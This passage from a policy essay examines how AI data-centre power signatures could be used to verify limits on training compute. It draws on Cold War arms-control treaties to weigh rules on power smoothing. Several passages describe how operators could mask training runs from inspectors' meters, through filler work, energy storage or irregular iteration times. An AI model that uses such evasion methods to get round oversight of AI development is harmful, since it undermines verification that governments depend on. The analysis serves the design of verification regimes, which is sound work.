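If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the country that received it could complain, and the country that supplied it had to provide an explanation or a new copy within 30 days. Each country also demonstrated its playback equipment and gave the other a chance to acquire it. The readable broadcast probably helped keep the tapes accurate, since a country that had recorded the flight itself could compare its recording with the tape.

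START I still protected some secrets. A country testing a missile handed over nearly all the telemetry, but had to identify only the measurements needed to work out acceleration and the times when stages separated and re-entry vehicles were released. The receiving country could try to interpret the other channels without help. Under the rules in the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, it could not publish any of the data without agreement.

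### New START's smaller exchange

START I expired in December 2009, and its replacement, New START, entered into force in February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). The new treaty limited numbers of warheads, missiles and bombers but not throw-weight, so verification depended much less on telemetry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes up to 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors could count the re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles. The purpose of the remaining telemetry exchange was "increased transparency", according to official treaty papers published by the Federation of American Scientists.

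The telemetry annex on the US Department of Defense's website banned encryption only on launches that a country intended to consider for the telemetry exchange. On all other launches, the country could deny access to its telemetry by any method. The treaty allowed an exchange on up to five launches a year, but the Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012), the two countries' joint body for running the treaty, settled on one launch each for the first round.

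The exchanged recordings were also shorter. Under a companion to the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), they stopped at the command for the release mechanism to separate from the last stage, so they left out the release of re-entry vehicles, which START I's data had covered.

| Treaty | Rule on encryption | Data the tester handed over |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Allowed unless it impeded verification | None |
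| START I | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Tapes and acceleration data from every flight test |
| New START | Banned only on launches considered for exchange | Recordings from an agreed number of launches, at first one a year |

The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, objected that Russia would probably share data from ageing missiles and hide tests of new ones. That is a weakness if the exchange is meant to catch cheating, but it matters less when inspectors can check the treaty's limits by counting warheads in person.

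Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The telemetry exchange ended after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the single five-year extension it permitted.

### Hiding from satellites

The general rule against concealment is older than the rules on telemetry. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement in the SALT I talks that froze their numbers of missile launchers. To verify compliance, each relied on "national technical means", its own satellites and other remote sensors. Under Article V, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), each country promised not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to use deliberate concealment measures that impeded verification. The Anti-Ballistic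 Missile Treaty of the same year contained the same promises, according to a summary by NTI, a US nonprofit.

Article V also let each country keep its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A country that already built something under a roof could continue, but a new roof might be a violation. The rule therefore worked best if each country knew what the other had been doing in 1972. The US delegation stressed at the time that the article mattered particularly for the fitting-out and berthing of submarines.

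According to a State Department report printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing, Soviet concealment around strategic weapons increased substantially in 1974. None of it prevented the United States from checking compliance with the agreements, but the United States complained because it might have done so if it had continued to grow. By early 1975, the Americans concluded that the concealment was no longer expanding.

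In 1977 the United States saw a large net over a missile launcher at a Soviet test range. The Soviets replied that the agreement did not apply to that activity, but later removed the net.

The dispute most like power smoothing was over the shelters American crews used while working on Minuteman missile silos. From 1962 to 1972 these shelters covered 28 or 65 square metres. In 1973, after the agreement, the crews switched to prefabricated ones of about 250 square metres while they modernised and strengthened the silos. Between four and twelve of these stood at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets argued that the new shelters could count as deliberate concealment. The Americans answered that the shelters served only to protect the work from the weather.

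Both descriptions could be accurate, since a shelter blocks a satellite's view whatever its purpose. Graybeal considered the complaint about the shelters the only legitimate one the Soviets had raised. In 1977 the United States reduced the size of the shelters by almost half, but the Soviets said the smaller ones still obstructed the view. The following year the United States offered to give them up.

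SALT II settled the question of silo shelters by prohibiting any that impeded verification by satellite, whatever their purpose. The treaty's general ban covered only measures that a country took deliberately to hinder verification, so under that ban alone the Soviets would have had to prove what the Americans intended.

### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to protect secrets at military bases and private factories that inspectors may enter. A member country that suspects a violation can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country. According to *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice of the location before the inspectors reach the country. The host must let them onto the site within 108 hours of their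 arrival.

Access is "managed", which means that the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data
- restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present
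- ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must also try to offer another way to resolve the suspicion. It has a right to protect national security but may not use it to hide a breach of the convention.

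The inspectors may collect only facts that bear on the suspected violation, and should begin with the least intrusive methods. None of them may be a citizen of the accusing country or the host. The convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows sensitive photographs and plans to stay locked up at the inspected site.

A host can satisfy this wording by making every reasonable effort, even if it fails to prove anything. Governments have also been reluctant to request challenge inspections. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request one. The rules on covering equipment have therefore hardly been tested in a serious dispute.

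New START let American crews cover the front section of a Trident II submarine missile before Russian inspectors viewed it. In 2014 the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed on a way to check that the crew had fitted the cover as in an earlier demonstration. The Americans measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor twice while the inspectors watched. The average had to be within three centimetres of an agreed figure, which was 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other.

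### A ban on masking

An agreement on data centres could follow one of three models from these treaties. It could ban masking, ban it only where it impedes verification, or allow it if the operator offers the inspector another way to check.

A complete ban on masking would expose the cadence of the site's power draw to an inspector at the grid connection, but also to any spy monitoring the public power line. The site's power swings would exceed Southern Company's cap, so the operator could not comply with both the treaty and its utility's rules.

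One possible solution is to follow START I's more selective ban, which kept data about the rocket stages readable but allowed some encryption of data about the front section. An AI agreement could similarly ban masking on the chips' side of an agreed meter and allow energy storage between that meter and the grid. The operator would have to give up filler work and power floors, and might also have to disable or remove capacitors inside the racks, some of which are already on sale. Negotiators would probably face demands to exempt existing equipment, as the Interim Agreement did. An exemption would encourage operators to install as much smoothing equipment as they could before the signing date, and would require an inventory of what each site had on that date.

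Another possibility is to borrow New START's occasional exchange and have the operator switch off its smoothing on a few days a year. If the operator chose the days, it could choose ones without a training run, much as critics expected Russia to share data on old missiles. If the inspector chose 12 days a year at random, the chance that at least one fell within a twelve-week run would be

1 − (1 − 84/365)¹² ≈ 96%

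That figure holds only if the operator can't pause the run when it learns that its site has been chosen. A pause would lower the site's total power unless the operator ran something else. The utility would also have to tolerate a day of large power swings, which a small site might arrange more easily than a large one.

### A ban only where masking impedes verification

Under SALT II's test, the operator could smooth its load up to a point. Such a limit is more practical for a power signature than it was for telemetry, because researchers can measure how much smoothing a detector tolerates. Removing half of the swing barely affected Kimpson and colleagues' tracker, and the 100 MW site could meet Southern Company's cap by removing less than that. An agreement could let the operator remove up to half of the swing within the tracker's frequency range, and the operator could then satisfy both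 the inspector and the utility. This arrangement would not satisfy the lab's security staff, because a spy could still count the iterations.

Graybeal's argument against precise definitions is weaker for an AI agreement, because American negotiators had to protect secret listening posts, whereas both parties to an AI agreement would know where the meter was and what it recorded. But his worry that a party could design around a definition still applies. An operator could remove exactly half of the swing and also make the iteration time irregular. The two sides would have to test such combinations before setting the limit, and revise it when somebody found a better way to evade it.

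A ban on "deliberate" concealment might not cover an operator who flattened its load completely to satisfy Alberta's strict rule. That operator would not be trying to hinder anyone, even though the inspector could no longer detect training. The rule on silo shelters is a better model because it depends only on whether the inspector's view is blocked. But under that rule the Alberta operator would again face conflicting obligations, unless it could give the inspector a reading taken elsewhere.

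### Masking with alternative access

The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach would let the operator keep its smoothing equipment and give the inspector another source of evidence. This approach suits power smoothing best because it doesn't require large swings on the public grid or proof of anyone's motives. An AI agreement could improve on the convention's "every reasonable effort" standard by listing the acceptable alternative evidence in advance.

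| Masking the operator keeps | Access it could offer in return |
|---|---|
| Storage at the edge of the site | A meter between the storage and the chips |
| Storage inside the racks | Meters inside racks that the inspector picks at random |
| Filler work on the chips | Re-execution of the declared work, with other evidence that nothing else ran |
| Dummy load in separate resistors | A second meter on the resistors |

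A check like the one on the Trident cover could also work for data centres. The operator could demonstrate its energy storage on a known load while both sides record how much the storage reduces power swings at each frequency. Inspectors could repeat the test later, and a different result would suggest that someone had added equipment or changed the storage settings.

The alternatives differ greatly in quality. Where storage at the edge of the site smooths the power draw, a meter behind it gives the inspector almost all the information that the smoothing hides. Re-execution does not yet work for full training runs, so an operator that relies on filler work could promise alternative access in good faith and have nothing adequate to offer. The agreement would have to specify what happens in that case. One option is to forbid a masking measure until its alternative has passed a joint test.

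### Where the comparison breaks down

Missile tests are short and occasional, while data centres run all the time. START I could let each country encrypt two tests a year of one missile type because a test series revealed almost as much with a couple of flights partly hidden. A data centre could finish a training run during an exempted period. If the 100 MW site could hide its load for two weeks a year, it would use about 30 gigawatt-hours in that time. At Parshall's rate for H100 chips, that is enough for 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the limit in some draft agreements.

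START I's 65-day delay for handing over missile-test tapes would be a problem in monitoring data centres. A country usually tests a missile many times before deploying it, so the other side loses little by receiving the tapes two months late. But an inspector who received a data centre's power records 65 days late would see no evidence of a twelve-week training run until more than three-quarters of it was over.

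Leaving a power signature readable is also riskier than leaving telemetry readable. A country that stopped encrypting its telemetry lost secrecy, but its missiles flew just as well. A data-centre operator that stops smoothing its power draw may damage equipment or lose its grid connection. It also reveals its signal to countries outside the agreement. That kind of exposure mattered less for telemetry, because the superpowers worried mainly about each other and had already agreed to let each other read the data.

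Even a fully readable power signature is weaker evidence than missile telemetry was. Analysts can calculate a missile's throw-weight directly from its acceleration, its thrust and the weight of the empty stage, but a data centre's energy use puts only a loose limit on the number of operations it has performed. A START-style ban on masking would therefore do little to enforce a cap on computation.

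The missiles belonged to the governments that signed the treaties, whereas most AI data centres belong to companies. A government can reveal its own secrets, but here it would be deciding for a company whose competitors may be based in the inspecting country. The best guide on this point is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires the host to allow the greatest possible access while taking account of constitutional rules on property and searches. In a 1993 background paper, the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress, said that verifying compliance unavoidably involved a trade-off with protecting trade secrets, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing for inspections in advance.

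A lab's secrets could leak even if it had prepared for an inspection. Under the OPCW's confidentiality rules, the director-general can discipline staff who disclose secrets, and in serious cases the organisation may lift their legal immunity, but the organisation itself is not liable. An AI company might therefore want its own government to promise compensation for leaks before it let inspectors near its server racks.

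## Who decides whether security or verification comes first

No agreement on AI compute is in force, so nobody can order an operator to keep its power signature readable for an inspector. For now, the company that designs the site mostly decides whether security or verification comes first, within limits its utility sets for other reasons. The last column of the table is an inference from each body's job.

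| Body | What it can require today | What it is likely to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Labs and data-centre companies | Storage, chip settings and meter positions at their own sites | Evidence that a future inspector will need |
| Security agencies | Protection of classified work | The cost of an agreement that nobody can verify |
| SL5 Task Force | Nothing, though labs can adopt its draft standard | Proof of compliance for outsiders |
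| Utilities and grid regulators | Limits on load swings as a condition of connection | Both spying and inspection |
| A future treaty body | Whatever its members agree to | Spies from countries outside the treaty |

A lab that adopts the draft SL5 standard still has a lot of freedom. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the lab designates the models that need protection, and its own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building. The building rules that apply also depend on which threats the lab prioritises, which may be only theft of parameters and encryption keys or may include sabotage and theft of research methods. A power signature reveals a lab's schedule and the rough size of its runs, so a lab concerned only with theft of parameters and keys has less reason to flatten it completely.

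The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that produced the draft, was founded in March 2025. About 100 people do its technical work, including security engineers from the labs, government specialists and staff of companies that rent out data-centre space. The draft's stated objectives are to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a lab's critical assets, and they do not include showing outsiders what the lab has been doing.

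One of its rules would help an inspector anyway. Each area that holds protected models must sit inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. A lab that followed the rule would find it much harder to split a secret training run among small sites, which are hard to find by monitoring the grid.

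Utilities have the most control over a data centre's power signature, since they can refuse to connect a site that breaks their limits. But an engineer at Southern Company or Alberta's grid operator will welcome a load that is flatter than the rules require.

Researchers have worked out a treaty body's tools in more detail than its powers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five use power monitoring to look for hidden sites. Their comparison covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so it does not address who would settle a dispute about masking.

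### What governments and companies have promised

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

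Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has since agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will assess controls on models, and none of the reported terms covers power meters, cables or undeclared sites. An auditor could still ask for power records to check that a company has disclosed all its large training runs, but the company that hires the auditor may be able to refuse.

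Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed these dates with the companies. His office also publishes the rules for secure government rooms that the SL5 draft adapts. If the accord's standards ever extend to buildings, an intelligence official would lead the government's side of the discussion. That would favour secrecy, though the official would also want to know what rival countries' data centres are doing.

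An earlier US executive order set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release, Newsday (2026) reported in June. A secretly trained model that stays inside the lab would never reach this review. The government kept the framework confidential, so it is hard to tell whether it addresses physical monitoring. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president in September to publish it.

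The Paris Call of 9 November has a wider range of signatories. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine heads of state or government and nine companies. Neither the United States nor China is among the signatories. The text mentions an urgent need for results in verification, but the commitments that follow concern model evaluation, incident reports and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to have mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training. A power meter could confirm such a shutdown fairly easily, but the declaration does not provide for power metering.

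At a summit in Barbados two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a multilateral framework on AI risks. He wanted countries to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports a suggested starting point of agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Basic oversight could include meters, but neither report mentions them.

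The proposal's future is uncertain. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so a successor will have to take it up. The United States has also been hostile to the general idea. In a speech described in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), its chief science adviser spoke of "the rejection of global governance". The administration might find an agreement with Beijing alone easier to accept than a new international inspectorate.

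The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes tamper-detecting power meters among the devices that engineers could add to existing hardware. The board speaks for its members, not for the UN. It found experts deeply divided on whether verification hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it could never be done.

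### The trade-off between transparency and security

Board members also warn of a "transparency-security tradeoff", which they consider most severe where basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal other strategic secrets.

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set out this trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though doing so could often save them money, because of the need for monitoring. Each side has to see enough to catch the other cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the monitored side can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold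 War.

A simple calculation applies the idea to a power meter. Suppose a secret training run is worth *G* to a government that gets away with it and costs *L* if the inspector catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating does not pay if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, or *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is four times *L*, the inspector has to catch at least 80% of such runs. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker caught 87% within a day in simulation, even against the strongest evasion they found. If smoothing reduced the detection rate to 10%, the penalty would have to be more than nine times the gain.

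The monitored side has a condition of its own. If the agreement is worth *V* to it, and there is a chance *s* that an enemy obtains the readings and uses them to do damage *D*, it should sign only if

*V* > *sD*

Complete masking can violate the first condition, and handing over raw readings can violate the second. A pass-or-fail output makes *D* much smaller and, as long as the device works, does not change *p*.

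Vaynman's later paper, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), argues that better sensors can make agreements easier to check but can also collect more of the information a host wants to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe is an example, since it recognises training well but also picks up fast signals that might reveal details of a model.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that limits on technologies with both military and civilian uses are hardest to agree on when outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is deeply embedded in the economy. Inspectors then have to look closely at many places full of unrelated secrets. AI data centres already nearly fit this description, because the same chips train models and serve customers. Masking removes one of the few outward differences between training models and serving customers,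 which by their argument makes an agreement less likely.

The trade-off is not necessarily fixed, because some measures serve both aims. The UN board's members expect the hardware needed for verification to overlap considerably with the hardware needed to protect models from theft. The theory may also overstate the importance of monitoring. Governments that see AI as a race they can win may not want a limit at all, in which case they would not negotiate one even if a perfect meter existed.

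*V* and *D* also fall on different parties. The government gets most of the benefit from an agreement, while a leak harms the company first. An intelligence agency will have to answer for the leak but probably gets little credit for a treaty that works. Each could weigh the same facts honestly and reach a different answer, so the outcome depends largely on which of them has the final word.

### Four ways to settle the question

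The arguments about the options below are inferences from evidence on metering and from older treaties, and are not any government's stated position.

A *national security veto* would let a country's security agencies refuse any meter or any limit on masking at the country's own sites. Their best argument is that a government can renegotiate an inspection rule but can't get back a stolen secret. Agencies may also know of spying operations they can't describe to the negotiators.

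But the other country would have a veto too, and both would probably use it to protect their most advanced sites, which an agreement most needs to cover. A single exemption could be enough to undermine the agreement, because at Parshall's rate for H100 chips, the 100 MW site with an average load of 89.5 MW would complete 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks. A veto is easier to defend if it applies only to meter positions inside the server halls and requires the government to offer another position.

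If verification came first, an operator would have to give up any masking that hinders the inspector. A compute limit that nobody can check is worth little, and the secrets that masking protects are modest compared with the model itself.

The strength of this case depends on what the treaty limits. If it bans large training runs, the cadence is valuable evidence, so it may be worth asking operators to give up filler work and storage inside the racks. If it caps the number of operations, which a power meter can't enforce, giving these up would help verification very little.

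*Masking on condition of equivalent access.* The operator could mask as it liked if it gave the inspector evidence of equal value from somewhere else. This is the most attractive rule on paper, but much depends on the meaning of "equivalent". One way to pin it down is a trial. Suppose the agreement requires the alternative to detect at least 95% of large training runs. The two sides stage *n* runs at the site with all the masking switched on, and the method passes if it detects every one. A method that really detects only 95% would pass with probability

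0.95ⁿ

This drops below 5% at 59 runs. The trial would take two and a half days if each run lasted an hour, and about two months if each lasted a day. It would not test tricks that nobody thought to include, so the two sides would have to repeat it as evasions improved.

The rule doesn't settle how to treat filler work, which has no adequate alternative yet. The parties should decide this when they sign, because once a dispute starts, each will know which answer favours it.

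A joint technical panel of engineers from both sides could examine contested equipment in private, much as the Cold War commissions discussed shelters and covers. The panel could establish whether a capacitor bank is larger than the utility's rule requires, and whether a detector still works behind it. It could run these tests in the neutral data centres that the UN board suggests the parties build and secure together.

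A panel with equal numbers from each side can tie, and a neutral chair may be hard to find. The UN board notes how hard it is to identify a third party whom everyone trusts to carry out audits. The panel could also be too slow. If it took 30 days to rule, the time START I allowed for replacing a faulty tape, more than a third of a twelve-week run would already be over.

The rule that applies while the panel deliberates may therefore matter more than its final decision. If the masking stays on, an operator with something to hide gains from every delay. If it has to come off, an inspector could use a weak objection to force an honest site to expose its power signature. A compromise would be to leave the masking in place and let inspectors put temporary meters on the chips' side of it, with the readings locked up at the site until the panel decides.

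Equivalent access is probably the best general rule of the four, with a panel to run the trials and a narrow veto over the server halls.

### Decisions made during construction

All four options assume that the inspector can put a meter in a useful place, but operators are already deciding whether that will be possible, without inspectors taking part. The SL5 Task Force has considered the same problem for security. Its first draft concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as construction and hardware purchases, because a lab can't add them quickly once the need is urgent. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to.

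Operators could plan for metering in the same way by reserving space for it. The metering point would be a locked compartment around an accessible length of cable or metal busbar, between the chips and any energy storage at the edge of the site. It would have room for two sensors and a duct for their signal cables, but no electronics until an agreement required them. The duct could lead to what the SL5 draft calls a Black Zone, an area with no network path to protected information. Inspectors could then service the meter's electronics without entering the most sensitive part of the building.

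Leaving this until later could be expensive. Suppose that fitting sensors to a finished site means switching off each main switchboard for a day. At a site like Meta's, with 83,000 chips on 60 switchboards, each shutdown would idle about 1,400 chips, and the whole job would cost as much computing as closing the site for a day. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, that comes to

83,000 × 24 × $2 ≈ $4 million

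Clamps that open and close around a cable might avoid some of the shutdowns, but they don't help where the conductors are solid bars inside a sealed casing. The expense is small compared with the cost of the site. A bigger concern is that an operator could cite the disruption to justify months of delay.

An empty compartment emits nothing, so it doesn't help a spy outside the fence. It might help one inside, because it marks a spot where the cadence is easy to read and has room for a hidden sensor. This adds little risk, since someone who can reach the compartment could probably reach the cable elsewhere. A lock, a tamper alarm and regular checks would reduce the added risk further. The duct needs more care where it passes through a shielded wall. Most of the security risk comes later, when the parties install a meter and people start to visit it.

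The operator could also photograph the cable routes before the walls are closed up and keep the photographs in a safe, while an outside body holds a digital fingerprint of them. Years later, an inspector could check the photographs against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered them, then use them to look for a second cable bypassing the meter. The photographs should not leave the site, because a saboteur could use them to locate the cables.

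A reserved point is of little use if capacitors in the racks or filler work on the chips have already smoothed the load. The operator would also have to buy racks whose smoothing it can turn off, or keep enough storage at the edge of the site to meet the utility's requirements without smoothing in the racks. Mistakes in the racks are easier to fix than mistakes in the wiring, because operators replace their chips every few years but seldom rebuild the power system.

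Several bodies could ask for reserved points without waiting for a treaty. The SL5 Task Force invites comments on its draft, and the companies in the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Utilities already specify metering equipment when they connect a large customer. Governments that fear looking eager for inspections may be the least willing to ask, though including a few locked compartments would not commit anyone to accepting an inspection.

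Existing data centres are also part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and had identified the facilities that house 15% of them. If that stock doubled before an agreement, and every new chip went into a site with reserved points, half of the world's chips would still be in older buildings, where inspectors would have to work with the existing wiring.
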